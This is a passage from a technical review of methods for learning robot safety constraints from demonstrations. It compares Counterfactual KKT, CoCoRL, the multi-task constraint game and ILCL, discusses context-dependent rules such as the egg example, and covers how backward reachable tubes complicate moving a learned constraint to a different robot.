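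The predictions aren't exact in practice, so Zhang and colleagues checked the selected versions against the true constraints in five simulated tasks. Between 92% and 100% of the selected versions contained a violation. The proof doesn't show which step was unsafe, and training raises the average over the whole stretch, which can mark harmless states as unsafe. Up to a quarter of the states in the selected versions were safe, depending on the task.

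The tasks used simulated walking robots, each with a hidden limit. The table shows how many steps out of 1,000 broke the limit for a policy trained with each learned constraint. ICSDICE is an earlier method that also learns from recordings that may contain violations. The results in the last column use a reward learned by a neural network instead of the known reward.

| Robot and hidden limit | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT | Counterfactual KKT, learned reward |
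|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, forward speed | 88 | 3 | 7 |
| Four-legged, joint speeds | 82 | 15 | 89 |
| One-legged, foot angle | 111 | 18 | 65 |
| Two-legged runner, position | 83 | 54 | 134 |
| Two-legged walker, forward speed | 170 | 74 | 138 |

Counterfactual KKT reduced violations in all five tasks when given the true reward. With a learned reward, it did worse than ICSDICE in two of the five tasks. The reward network can predict rewards accurately but still get their slopes wrong, and the KKT conditions depend on the slopes. Training the network to match the true slopes reduced violations in all five tasks, but that requires the true reward, which nobody is likely to have for a household task.

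The results also show what each half of the method contributes. In the first task, 77% of the states in a set of test recordings were safe. Training only on the altered versions produced a constraint that allowed none of the states, as it did in the other four tasks. Training only on the KKT conditions allowed 99%, because they apply only to states that the demonstrator visited. The full method allowed 68%. It forbade too much in all five tasks, though far less than an unrestricted maximum-likelihood search would.

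In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues compared the learned unsafe regions with the real ones. The average overlap was 0.71 for Counterfactual KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE, where 1 is a perfect match. Robots that planned routes with Counterfactual KKT's constraint still spent 4–9% of their time in the unsafe regions, compared with 14–21% for ICSDICE. Some of that time comes from the controller cutting across corners, since even a planner with the true map spent up to 6% of its time there.

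These violation rates are far too high for a hot pan. The phrase "without unsafe data" in the paper's title applies only to learning the constraint. Zhang and colleagues used the additional recordings that may contain violations to train the walking policies, so the methods could be compared on equal terms.

### Constraints from video

Most of these methods need the exact state of the robot and its surroundings, which a home robot doesn't have. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (Qiu, Zhang et al., 2026) starts from video with depth information. Its method, Keypoint Constraint Learning, uses existing vision models to outline the objects in the first frame, choose a few recognisable points on each one and track them in three dimensions. This represents a cup, for example, as two or three moving points instead of thousands of pixels.

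The method then applies the KKT conditions to these points, assuming that the demonstrator wants to move them as little as possible. It considers two main kinds of constraint. One sets a minimum distance between a point and the centre of another object. The other limits how far the line between two points may lean from an axis, which can express "keep the cup upright". Constraints may differ between the stages of a task. For example, a cup must stay upright while the robot carries it but not while the robot pours from it. The method can identify where one stage ends and the next begins.

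Qiu and colleagues compared the method with three others in simulation. K-VIL imitates the movement of the points, MBIRL learns a reward without strict limits, and ReKep uses a vision-language model to propose constraints. The table shows the percentage of runs that avoided the obstacle.

| Task | Keypoint Constraint Learning | K-VIL | ReKep | MBIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving around an obstacle | 100% | 99.7% | 60.8% | 7.0% |
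| Carrying a cup past an obstacle | 100% | 97.1% | 97.7% | 2.1% |
| Moving a rope past an obstacle | 92% | not tested | 24% | 82% |

The paper also reports how often each method kept the clearance that Keypoint Constraint Learning had inferred from the demonstrations. K-VIL kept it in only 18.4% of the driving runs. Obstacle avoidance is the fairer measure, because the other methods weren't designed to keep a clearance inferred by another method. The large gap between K-VIL's two success rates suggests that the inferred clearance was wider than the obstacle required.

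Every run on real hardware succeeded, in tasks that included carrying and pouring from a cup and placing a hammer on a shelf. But Qiu and colleagues ran only five or six trials per task, and five successes in five trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%.

The learned distances are fairly sensitive to tracking errors. In the driving task, noise of 1 centimetre in each coordinate produced an error of about 1.5 centimetres in the clearance, and noise of 5 centimetres produced an error of about 7. To compensate, the planner can widen the learned clearance. In the rope task, allowing for tracking errors and an assumed error in the learned model of how the points move increased the clearance from 38.0 to 39.3 centimetres. The planner can add a further margin for prediction errors that build up as the robot carries out its plan.

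The demonstrator only has to provide a video of the task, which an end-user could do. But researchers still chose the kinds of constraint the method could learn. It can use two points on a cup to learn that the demonstrator kept it upright, but those points don't describe the liquid inside. A robot that learned from someone carrying a full cup would therefore keep an empty one just as level, and it couldn't learn that hot oil needs a gentler stop than cold water.

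### Asking for informative demonstrations

In the three-route example, nobody had a reason to enter Y, so the learner can't tell whether it is safe. The learner could request a demonstration between a start and a goal whose shortest connecting route crosses Y. Y is safe if the demonstrator crosses it, and probably unsafe if they go around.

Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, automate this choice. They first use the KKT conditions to find points where earlier demonstrations touched the constraint boundary. They then fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the constraint and the uncertainty of that estimate at every point. They draw several constraints from this model that fit the data so far and find the most uncertain point on the boundary of each. They then choose a start and a goal on either side of that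 point, so that the shortest safe path should touch the boundary there. They add the new demonstrations to the model and repeat the process.

The comparison method picked starts and goals at random. For three obstacles and a simulated wheeled robot, the active method correctly classified 99.6–100% of test points as safe or unsafe, compared with 94.9–99.1% for the random method. For a simulated quadcopter and an hourglass-shaped obstacle, the active method scored 99.2% and the random method 94.2%, so the active method made about a seventh as many errors. Most of the difference was near the edges of the obstacles, where a robot that takes short paths will often travel. Qiu and colleagues report that the active method also did better on a seven-joint arm, but they give no accuracy figure because it is hard to sample test points in a seven-dimensional space.

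The approach seems well suited to end-users, since carrying a cup from one place to another is much easier than answering a question about barrier functions. But the simulated demonstrations came from an optimiser that always found a locally shortest safe path. A person would be less consistent, and might resent having to carry a cup between odd places to help the robot learn the constraints.

The requests can also be unsafe. The method looks for starts and goals close to the suspected boundary, and for some requests it accepted a starting point if the model gave it a 30% chance of being safe. An unsafe start can't hurt an optimiser, but it could hurt a person. A person would probably refuse to start with the cup hanging over the table's edge. That refusal would be good evidence about the edge, but the method can't use it because it learns only from completed demonstrations.

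## Constraints shared by many tasks, and those that depend on the task

If someone only carries cups to the sink, their demonstrations never visit most of the table or the air beyond its edge. If they also wipe the table and lay it for dinner, their demonstrations cover almost the whole surface but still never go past the edge. Demonstrations of varied tasks can therefore distinguish what is forbidden from what is merely unused. Suppose each new task has a 20% chance of crossing a given harmless spot. The chance that no task has crossed it is 80% after one task, 11% after ten and about 1% after twenty.

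*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a learning method. Its example is a kitchen robot that shouldn't break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. The method extends the reasoning about avoided shortcuts to many tasks. It assumes that the learner knows the reward for each task and that all the tasks share the same constraints.

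### A game between policies and a constraint

Kim and colleagues describe learning as a game. Each of the $K$ tasks has a policy player, which looks for the most rewarding behaviour that the current constraint allows. A single constraint player looks for a constraint that the demonstrators satisfy and the policy players violate. The game has four steps:

1. Remove every candidate constraint that the demonstrator violates, on average, in any task.
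2. For each task, train a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint.
3. From the remaining candidates, choose the constraint that the policies trained so far violate most in total.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the constraint that works best on held-out data.

In symbols, the objective is

$$\max_{c}\; \min_{\pi^{1},\dots,\pi^{K}}\; \max_{\lambda^{1},\dots,\lambda^{K}>0}\; \sum_{i=1}^{K} \Big[ \lambda^i\big(J(\pi^i,c) - J(\pi_E^i,c)\big) - \big(J(\pi^i,r^i) - J(\pi_E^i,r^i)\big)\Big].$$

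Here $J(\pi,f)$ is the average total of $f$ that policy $\pi$ collects in a run, $r^i$ is the reward for task $i$, and $\pi_E^i$ is the demonstrator's policy. The first difference in the sum measures how much more a policy violates the constraint than the demonstrator does, and the second measures how much more reward it earns. The weight $\lambda^i$ sets how heavily the constraint counts in task $i$.

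In the earlier three-route example, X lies on a shortcut and is forbidden, while Y is harmless but out of the way. If a second task gives the demonstrator a reason to cross Y, Step 1 removes every constraint that forbids Y. The policies first take the shortcut through X, so the constraint player forbids X. After that, the policies take the same detour as the demonstrator, and the constraint player adds no more constraints.

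### What the game can guarantee

Recovering the exact constraint would take a very large number of tasks. Kim and colleagues' identifiability lemma states when demonstrations determine the true constraint up to its scale. It requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs. Each policy must be optimal, reach the constraint's limit, and not be a mixture of the others. A grid with 100 cells and 5 possible moves has 500 such pairs, so it would need 500 expert policies. The seven-joint arm that needed 10 million cells for its joint angles would need at least 10 million policies.

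As printed, the lemma also fails to rule out a constraint that has the same value for every state-action pair, because it compares how often the experts visit each pair, and each expert's frequencies add up to 1. This hardly matters in practice. Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery "a red herring on realistic problems", and a robot needs to know the constraint only in the states that its tasks give it a reason to visit.

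They prove a weaker guarantee for new tasks that come at random from the same source as the demonstrated ones. With high probability, the game finds a constraint whose policies satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi,c^*)-J(\pi_E,c^*)\big] \le (\bar\epsilon+3\epsilon)\,T, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi,r)-J(\pi_E,r)\big] \ge -2\epsilon T.$$

The averages are over tasks, $c^*$ is the true constraint, and $T$ is the number of steps in a run. The term $\bar\epsilon$ shrinks as the game goes on, and $\epsilon$ shrinks as the number of tasks grows. In words, the robot is almost as safe as the demonstrator and earns almost as much reward.

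This still takes far more tasks than a household could demonstrate. With 1,000 candidate constraints, 95% confidence and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the reward half of the guarantee alone needs about 2,100 tasks. The safety half would then allow the robot up to 15 more unsafe steps per 100 than the demonstrator, if each unsafe step has a cost of 1. This limit is also an average over tasks, so a robot that is safe with plates could still be dangerous with knives. These are worst-case figures, and the method needed far fewer tasks in simulation.

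### Tests on a simulated four-legged robot

Kim and colleagues first tested single tasks, using a simulated four-legged robot called the ant and 20 demonstrations per task. One hidden constraint limited the robot's speed, and the other kept it on one side of a sloping line. They compared the game with Chou and colleagues' method, which they had to adapt. The original method samples better-scoring routes, which isn't practical for runs of more than 1,000 steps, so they searched for better-scoring policies instead. The last two columns compare the learned policy with the demonstrator.

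| Hidden constraint | Method | Error in learned constraint | Reward | Constraint cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Game, 10 rounds | 0.000 | 72 higher | 134 lower |
| Position | Adapted sampling | 0.311 | 385 lower | 1,958 higher |
| Speed | Game, 10 rounds | 0.006 | 47 higher | 22 higher |
| Speed | Adapted sampling | 0.246 | 28 higher | 135 higher |

The game recovered both constraints almost exactly, but the candidates were restricted to linear functions of the relevant quantity, so the learner did not have to identify whether speed or position mattered. With noise added to the demonstrator's actions, the game no longer recovered the exact constraint, though the resulting policy was as safe as the demonstrator and earned more reward.

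The multi-task test used a maze with ten goals and two starting points. The robot could walk through the walls, with a penalty of 1 per step. After one round, the policies matched the demonstrators' reward and violations across all ten tasks. With more rounds, the learned constraint nearly reproduced the maze's walls.

When Kim and colleagues learned a constraint from a single task, it included walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. They also trained ten separate constraints and combined them by averaging them or taking the strictest, but neither method worked. A constraint learned from one task forbids places that only other tasks use, so the learner has to pool the demonstrations before learning a constraint.

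This is good evidence that pooling helps when tasks share the constraint. However, the experiment used the same ten goals for training and testing, and a maze wall is a much simpler constraint than a rule about plates. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) builds on the same game to train a barrier function, which a safety filter could use to enforce the learned constraint.

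### Learning without rewards

Few people could write down the reward for laying a table. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, therefore developed CoCoRL, which needs only safe demonstrations and a list of features. A feature is a measurable quantity such as the time a robot spends near the stove. CoCoRL computes each demonstrated policy's average feature totals, $f(\pi_i)$, and treats a new policy as safe if its totals are a weighted average of the demonstrated ones:

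$$f(\pi) = \sum_i w_i\, f(\pi_i), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the demonstrations. Suppose each constraint sets an upper limit on a weighted sum of the features. If every demonstration stays within these limits, any average of them does too, so the whole set is safe. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set is guaranteed safe without further assumptions.

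Suppose a demonstration of one task keeps the gripper near the stove for 2 seconds and near the table's edge for 8, and a demonstration of another keeps it near the stove for 6 seconds and near the edge for 2. CoCoRL accepts a new policy with 4 seconds near the stove and 5 near the edge, because it is halfway between the two demonstrations. It rejects a policy with 2 seconds near each, although that policy seems safer than either demonstration. CoCoRL has no information about whether time near the stove is a hazard or a requirement of the task, such as watching a pot.

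CoCoRL's proof applies only if the features capture the hazard. Suppose the only feature is the gripper's average sideways position, and one demonstration passes 10 centimetres to the left of a vase while another passes 10 centimetres to the right. A path straight through the vase has the average of their two feature values, so any limit on sideways position that allows both demonstrations also allows the collision. CoCoRL would need a feature that counts collisions, which means whoever chooses the features must already know roughly what could go wrong.

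The method may also need many recordings. The theory assumes the learner knows the average totals for each demonstrated policy, but a person provides only individual runs, so the learner has to estimate those totals. For ten tasks, ten features, one constraint and a discount factor of 0.9 (which gives later steps less weight), the bound requires about 265 recordings of each task to keep violations within a tenth of the largest possible total, with 95% confidence.

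Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL on grids and on a simulated road junction. There, it learned constraints from cars turning left and right, then had to drive straight on. It stayed safe in this test and in another where the surrounding drivers became more aggressive. It needed about 200 demonstrations to achieve high rewards. With fewer, the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside the safe set, and the car stopped before the junction. Methods that included the constraints in a learned reward mostly avoided crashes, but they violated speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward.

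### Known rewards or demonstrated mixtures

Lindner and colleagues object that methods assuming known rewards are often unrealistic. They also prove that adding a single penalty to every task's reward can't always reproduce what the demonstrators did. Suppose a robot may use a narrow corridor in at most half of its runs, and the corridor saves 2 minutes in one task and 5 in another. No single penalty gives the right behaviour in both tasks. A penalty of 2 minutes would make the robot always use the corridor in the second task, and a penalty of 5 would make it never use the corridor in the first.

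Kim and colleagues correctly reply that this result doesn't apply to their method, because each task has its own weight $\lambda^i$. One baseline in the CoCoRL paper knew the rewards but used a single shared penalty, so the comparison with it is also weak evidence about Kim and colleagues' game.

They criticise CoCoRL for making the robot replay earlier behaviour, which they say means it can't meaningfully generalise and may do very badly on a new task. This seems too strong, because CoCoRL mixes feature totals rather than whole movements, which is how it could learn to drive straight on from demonstrations of cars turning. But the concern is partly right, since CoCoRL can reject a policy that is better than every demonstration, as the stove example shows. The two groups worked at the same time and didn't test their methods against each other.

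For a home robot, the choice depends on whether a reward or a list of hazards is easier to write. Travel time is a reasonable reward for carrying things across a room, so the game seems to suit such tasks better. For wiping or cooking, the list of hazards may be easier to write.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid both requirements. Its method sorts unlabelled demonstrations into groups, learns what each group prefers, and infers the constraints that all groups share. In a small grid, some simulated demonstrators preferred grass and others rocks, and none could enter water. The error in the inferred constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods. Sorting the demonstrators probably contributed little to this improvement, because the error was almost the same when the method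 put everyone into one group (0.0267, against 0.0233 with two groups). The method also wrongly forbade some harmless cells that neither group had visited.

### When one task breaks another task's rule

All three methods assume that the constraints are the same in every task. This assumption holds for "don't break plates" but fails for "don't break eggs", because a robot must keep eggs intact while shopping but has to break them to make an omelette. Step 1 of the game removes any constraint that a demonstrator violates. A single omelette demonstration therefore removes "don't break eggs" for shopping too, no matter how many shopping demonstrations keep the eggs intact.

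CoCoRL has the same problem. If the shopping demonstrations break no eggs and the omelette demonstration breaks three, the convex hull includes policies that break up to three eggs. CoCoRL could then accept a shopping policy that breaks eggs if its other features also fit within the hull. Shah and colleagues' method can forbid only states that nobody visited, so it can't forbid broken eggs either.

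In their experiments, Kim and colleagues used a softer rule than step 1, which could cause the opposite error. They trained a neural network's output towards 1 on states that the policies visited and −1 on states that the demonstrators visited. Suppose that nine in ten of the training examples with broken eggs come from policies and the rest come from the cook. The best output for broken eggs is then $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, well above the threshold of 0.5 that they used to draw the maze's walls, so the robot would protect the eggs while shopping but couldn't make an omelette.

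Pooling also weakens limits that vary by degree. In the earlier open-jar example, the speed limit was 0.6 metres per second where nobody could slip and 0.2 where someone could. If a learner pools demonstrations from a marked-off factory floor and an older adult's home, the factory recordings show that 0.6 is allowed. The robot may then carry jars through the home at three times the safe speed. If the factory demonstrators sometimes let water spill onto the floor because it did no harm there, the learner drops the "do not spill" constraint altogether.

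Each task added to the pool rules out more false constraints, but it also adds another chance that a legitimate exception will remove a real one. A company that combined recordings from thousands of homes and factories could end up with little more than the constraints that hold in all of them.

### Adding context to the state

The learner can keep the egg rule if it knows which task each demonstration belongs to. The constraint then becomes $c(s,a,z)$, where the context $z$ is either "shopping" or "cooking". The cook never breaks an egg while shopping, so the omelette demonstration no longer violates "don't break eggs while shopping", and step 1 keeps that constraint.

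| | Shopping | Making an omelette |
|---|---|---|
| What the demonstrators did | Broke no eggs, although careless packing was faster | Broke three eggs |
| Rule from pooled demonstrations | Breaking eggs allowed | Breaking eggs allowed |
| Rule with context added | Breaking eggs forbidden | Breaking eggs allowed |
| Rule with context added, but no shopping demonstrations | Undecided | Breaking eggs allowed |

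In the case shown in the last row, the learner needs demonstrations in every context, and in each context they have to show someone declining a shortcut. With four contexts, the 100-cell grid would need 2,000 expert policies instead of 500. Ten demonstrations for each of the 12,000 combinations of task, object, room and person counted earlier would total 120,000.

Separating the contexts also gives up the benefit of pooling demonstrations. A demonstration of wiping the table no longer shows that the same part of the table is safe for cups, unless the learner knows that this rule doesn't depend on the task. A sensible design would share the rule about table edges across tasks and keep the rule about eggs separate, but someone has to decide which rules to share.

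A learner should need fewer demonstrations when contexts vary smoothly than when they are distinct tasks, such as shopping and cooking, because it can interpolate between them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of merging onto a highway, where the safe gap between cars depends on speed, traffic and weather. A learner with demonstrations at 60 and 100 kilometres per hour can estimate the gap at 80.

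The learner may also find some of the context within a demonstration. For example, the keypoint method of Qiu and colleagues separates carrying a cup from pouring, so a 30-degree tilt limit learned from carrying needn't apply to pouring.

### Learning rules about the order of events

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns constraints that depend on what has already happened. It writes them in temporal logic, the kind of language that SafeManip uses for its household rules. The egg rule could be

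$$\text{CookingStarted} \;\mathcal{R}\; \text{EggsIntact}.$$

The symbol $\mathcal{R}$ stands for "release". The formula means that the eggs must stay intact up to the moment cooking starts, or for the whole run if cooking never starts. The shopper and the cook both satisfy this rule, so a learner can pool their demonstrations without discarding the rule.

Cho and colleagues adapt the game between policies and a constraint. Their constraint player is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of formulas and improves it by swapping parts between formulas or changing them at random. A formula scores higher the more runs of earlier policies it rejects, but it scores zero if it rejects even one demonstration. A penalty on length favours simple formulas. The policy player then trains a robot to earn reward under the best formula, adding to the state a small memory of how far the robot has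 progressed through the formula. This memory is a form of context that the robot can work out itself.

ILCL was tested on four simulated tasks, with 20 demonstrations for each of two navigation tasks and 100 each for wiping a surface and pushing a peg into a shallow hole. One navigation rule was to always avoid red areas and to avoid blue areas until reaching a green one. ILCL learned nearly the same rule, with minimum distances of 0.205 from red instead of 0.2, and 0.267 from blue instead of 0.25.

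The robots still often broke the hidden rules. ILCL's violation rate reached 32.5% in the training environments and 63.3% when the peg task moved to new hole angles. It did better than the five other methods, including the multi-task game. In new environments, those methods violated the rules in more than 85.9% of runs, except for one that often got stuck at the starting point in the wiping task.

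To judge the rules separately from the policies, Cho and colleagues looked at runs that fully obeyed example rules ILCL had learned. The table shows how often these runs still broke the hidden rule.

| Hidden rule | Violations among runs that obeyed the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Avoid red always, and blue until reaching green | 1.3% |
| Visit red, green and blue in that order | 18.5% |
| Press on the surface only between two points | 0% |
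| Keep the peg in contact while tilting and inserting it | 11.2% |

Most of the 63.3% violation rate in the peg task therefore seems to come from policies that didn't obey the learned rule. Cho and colleagues attribute the rate partly to their training method, which softens the rule in favour of reward, and partly to a strict measure that counts even one bad time step as a violation. The violations were usually small. A safety filter that enforced the learned rule might prevent many of them, but it would need a model of how the peg moves.

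On a real Franka arm, the learned rule carried over to holes tilted by 90, 60 and −25 degrees, although the demonstrations had covered tilts of only 10 degrees either way. Each new hole took four hours of training with up to 10,000 steps on the real robot. The paper shows successful insertions but gives no success rate.

ILCL only partly solves the problem of context. It can learn the egg rule because an event separates the two cases, if the robot can detect that event. But when a robot stays in a factory or a home all day, its recordings contain no event that separates the two settings. The researchers also gave every method the features that the hidden rules used, such as the distance to the nearest red area. For the egg rule, someone would have to supply a signal for "cooking has started".

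### Newer work on constraints that vary

Few recent methods infer context-dependent constraints directly from demonstrations. Even the method that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026 learns a single constraint on states and actions, with no input for context. To work around this, researchers have tried sorting the demonstrations, adapting quickly to each new case, and taking the rules from another source.

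*Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, by Qiao, Liu and colleagues, presents a method for separating demonstrators who respect different constraints. The method estimates which states and actions are typical of each kind of demonstrator, assigns each recording to the kind it matches best, and learns a separate constraint for each group. It could separate shoppers from cooks without labels. But it groups people by their behavior, not the reason for it, so it might learn different constraints for a cautious shopper and a hurried one. When the robot starts a new task, it also needs some other way to determine which group's constraint to use.

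*Meta Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Zhu, 2024) reduces the number of demonstrations that each new task requires. The method learns a starting estimate of the reward and constraints from related tasks, then adjusts it using a few demonstrations of the new one. The constraints may therefore differ between tasks, provided that they are similar enough for the starting estimate to help. The paper also bounds the error on a new task. The method would probably struggle with an egg rule that reverses between tasks, because averaging "forbidden" and "required" gives a poor starting estimate.

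*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) shows that a learner can infer a lot from a few demonstrations when it has prepared for the range of possible constraints. The learner infers the constraints of a partner robot that is handling an object with a demonstrator. With two arms on mobile bases, the error in the inferred constraints fell from 0.190 after one demonstration to 0.009 after eight. With fixed bases, observing the demonstrator as well as the constrained robot roughly halved the error, because the object connects them and the demonstrator has to respond to the partner's limits. A household robot might learn a new user's limits in a similar way, if its designers could list in advance the kinds of limits people have.

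Qiu and colleagues' active method could also help if it chose the context of each demonstration as well as the start and goal. It could then select one shopping trip with eggs instead of many with tins, but nobody seems to have built such a version.

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) instead infers the rules from the scene. *OLED* (2026) uses a language model to write rules from task descriptions, and stores each rule in three parts: when it applies, what counts as a violation, and which exceptions are legitimate. An egg rule could apply to any task that involves carrying food, treat a cracked shell as a violation, and list cooking as an exception. The robot would then have the shopping rule without any shopping demonstrations, but the rule would reflect what the language model associates with eggs, not what this household's members do.

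A robot with many such rules still has to select the ones that apply. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) identifies this as a key challenge for any reusable collection of constraints, along with updating the collection when new situations arise. For example, a robot handling eggs would have to recognise that the shopping is over and that the person now wants an omelette.

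## What else a learned constraint records: the robot, the interface and mistakes

Even a learner that has the context can infer the wrong rule. The demonstrations show only that demonstrators avoided certain states and movements, possibly for reasons unrelated to any safety rule. For example, the robot may brake poorly, or the joystick may make the direct route awkward. Demonstrators also make mistakes, which can hide a real rule.

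### Why the learner finds the tube

In 2025, researchers proved that under ideal conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers the backward reachable tube, not just the failure set. The failure set might be, for example, the states in which a cup has gone over the table's edge. The tube also contains the states in which the cup is still on the table but moving too fast for the robot to stop it.

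The proof begins with a short lemma, which says that a demonstrator who never enters the failure set never enters the tube either. From inside the tube, every possible sequence of actions leads to failure, so a run that touched the tube would later contain a failure. (If the tube allows for bad luck, such as someone knocking the arm, a lucky demonstrator could pass through it unharmed. The lemma therefore needs a demonstrator who would have stayed safe anyway.)

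The theorem then follows one round of learning:

1. Train a policy on the task reward with no constraint. The training adds a bonus for randomness, called entropy, so the policy visits every state at least occasionally.
2. Train a classifier to tell the policy's states from the demonstrator's. If $\rho_\pi(s)$ and $\rho_E(s)$ are how often the policy and the demonstrator visit state $s$, the best classifier is

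$$\hat c(s) = \log \frac{\rho_\pi(s)}{\rho_E(s)}.$$

3. Inside the tube, $\rho_E(s) = 0$ by the lemma, so $\hat c(s)$ is infinite.
4. Outside the tube, assume that the demonstrator also acts with some randomness and so visits every safe state occasionally. Then $\hat c(s)$ is finite.

The states with an infinite score are exactly the tube. Some invented visiting rates show how much depends on the fourth step:

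| State | Policy's visits | Demonstrator's visits | $\hat c(s)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the table | 20% | 10% | 0.7 |
| Safe corner, seldom used | 5% | 0.1% | 3.9 |
| Too fast and too near the edge to stop | 1% | 0% | infinite |
| Safe corner, never used | 1% | 0% | infinite |

The learner can't distinguish the last two rows. Demonstrations of several tasks help, because the theorem then requires only that the demonstrations together cover the safe states.

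Real learners can't output infinity, so they use a cut-off. Under Kim and colleagues' training rule for their multi-task game, with equal numbers of examples from the policies and the demonstrators, a cut-off of 0.6 forbids any state that the policies visit more than four times as often as the demonstrators do. This cut-off would also forbid the seldom-used corner.

Recovering the tube is useful for a robot that will only ever use its own demonstrations, because a safety filter has to keep the robot out of the tube. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* uses the theorem to label states in simulated runs as safe or unsafe, then trains a barrier function on the labels. In four simulated systems, including a car and a quadrotor, the resulting filters did about as well as filters trained on the true labels. But the method needs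 a model of the robot's dynamics, and an end-user would have no obvious way to choose its cut-off, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 depending on the system.

### Brakes that look like a rule

The tube causes problems when the constraint is reused on a second robot. Suppose two robots carry cups towards a table's edge at 1 metre per second. The first brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared and needs $v^2/2b = 1$ metre to stop. The second brakes at 5 metres per second squared and needs 0.1 metres. The rule is the same for both ("don't go over the edge"), but at that speed the first robot's learned keep-out zone is ten times as deep as the second needs.

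If the learned constraint takes speed into account, the second robot can still approach the edge, but more slowly than necessary. Ten centimetres from the edge, it could safely travel at 1 metre per second, but the inherited constraint limits it to 0.32. The result is worse if the constraint uses position alone and every demonstration ran at full speed. The zone is then 1 metre deep at any speed, so an entire 60-centimetre worktop would be off limits.

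The theorem was tested on two simulated vehicles with a circular obstacle of radius 1. Each vehicle drifted forwards at a speed of 0.6 and could change that speed in either direction, by up to 1.5 for the agile vehicle and 0.7 for the other. They had similar limits on turning. Disturbances could push either vehicle at up to 0.6 in each direction. The agile vehicle could reverse at 0.9 but the other at only 0.1, so a strong push could force the less agile one into the obstacle from some distance away.

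For each vehicle, the researchers collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals, then ran the multi-task game with three random seeds. They also computed the true tubes on a grid of 8 million states. The agile vehicle's tube was nearly the same as the obstacle, while the less agile vehicle's was visibly larger. The learned constraints resembled the tubes but did not match them perfectly, which the researchers attribute to the limited number of starts and goals.

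Earlier experiments mostly used agile simulated robots, for which the tube and the failure set are almost the same. This may be why the problem went unnoticed for so long.

### Moving the constraint to another robot

The researchers inferred the effects of transferring a constraint by comparing the sets, without driving one vehicle under the other's constraint. A constraint learned from a less agile robot makes a more agile robot too cautious. It can also make a task impossible if the new robot has to start or finish inside the zone the constraint forbids.

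In the other direction, a constraint learned from a very agile robot is close to the failure set. A less agile robot can use it well if it plans ahead instead of only checking its current state. In the braking example, the robot with weak brakes could be half a metre from the edge at 1 metre per second and still satisfy the constraint learned on the robot with strong brakes. It would then go over the edge at 0.7 metres per second, even under full braking. If it instead treats the states the constraint forbids as a failure set and works out its own tube around them, it gets the correct stopping distance of 1 metre.

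The researchers also argue that a constraint learned from a moderately agile robot makes a less agile one over-cautious. This seems to be a mistake, at least when the more agile robot can do everything the other can, as in their setup. If the less agile robot can follow a path and stay safe forever, so can the more agile robot, which means the path never enters the more agile robot's tube. The inherited constraint therefore doesn't rule out anything the less agile robot could safely do.

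In an older experiment, *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* took a constraint learned on a simulated four-legged ant and applied it to an ant with two disabled legs and to a simple point-shaped robot. Only robots trained with this constraint matched expert performance, while those trained with constraints from two baseline methods earned less reward than a robot that ignored constraints. The successful transfer to the disabled ant is consistent with the theory, which predicts that it should work because this ant is less agile than the original.

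How the learner stores the rule also affects whether the robot follows it in a new setting. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a learned constraint with a learned penalty added to the reward. Suppose a short path through an unsafe spot earns 2 and a safe detour earns 1. A penalty of 1.5 on the spot explains why the demonstrator took the detour. If the short path earns 2.5 in a new setting and the detour earns 0.5, the short path still earns 1 after the penalty, so the robot takes it. A hard constraint on the spot would still forbid the short path.

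Yue and colleagues raised the rate of random movements from 5% to 10% in four small grid worlds, and the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15. After these changes, learned penalties produced unsafe policies, while learned constraints kept the robot safe. Penalties needed fewer samples to learn, but constraints seem worth the extra samples for a robot that will be moved to a new home or given new tasks.

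Their safety guarantee covers only actions that break the rules in both settings. A robot with weak brakes that inherited the 10-centimetre zone would have no such guarantee for the other 90 centimetres. They prove that the new policy also performs nearly as well as possible only if the two settings have similar dynamics.

### Separating the rule from the robot

To recover the failure set itself, the researchers behind the theorem propose collecting demonstrations on robots with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that all of them forbid:

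$$\hat c(s) = \min_i \hat c_i(s).$$

The intersection leaves out a state that is unrecoverable for a robot with weak brakes but fine for one with strong brakes. It keeps states where a cup has already gone over the edge, since those are failures for every robot. Nobody seems to have tested this proposal yet, and it has two weaknesses. First, if one robot is better than the others at everything, the intersection is just that robot's tube, so the others add nothing. The method gains most from robots with different strengths, such as one that brakes well and one that turns well. Second, the intersection omits any dangerous state that even one of the learned constraints misses. If each of ten constraints independently misses 2% of the dangerous states, the combined constraint misses about 18%.

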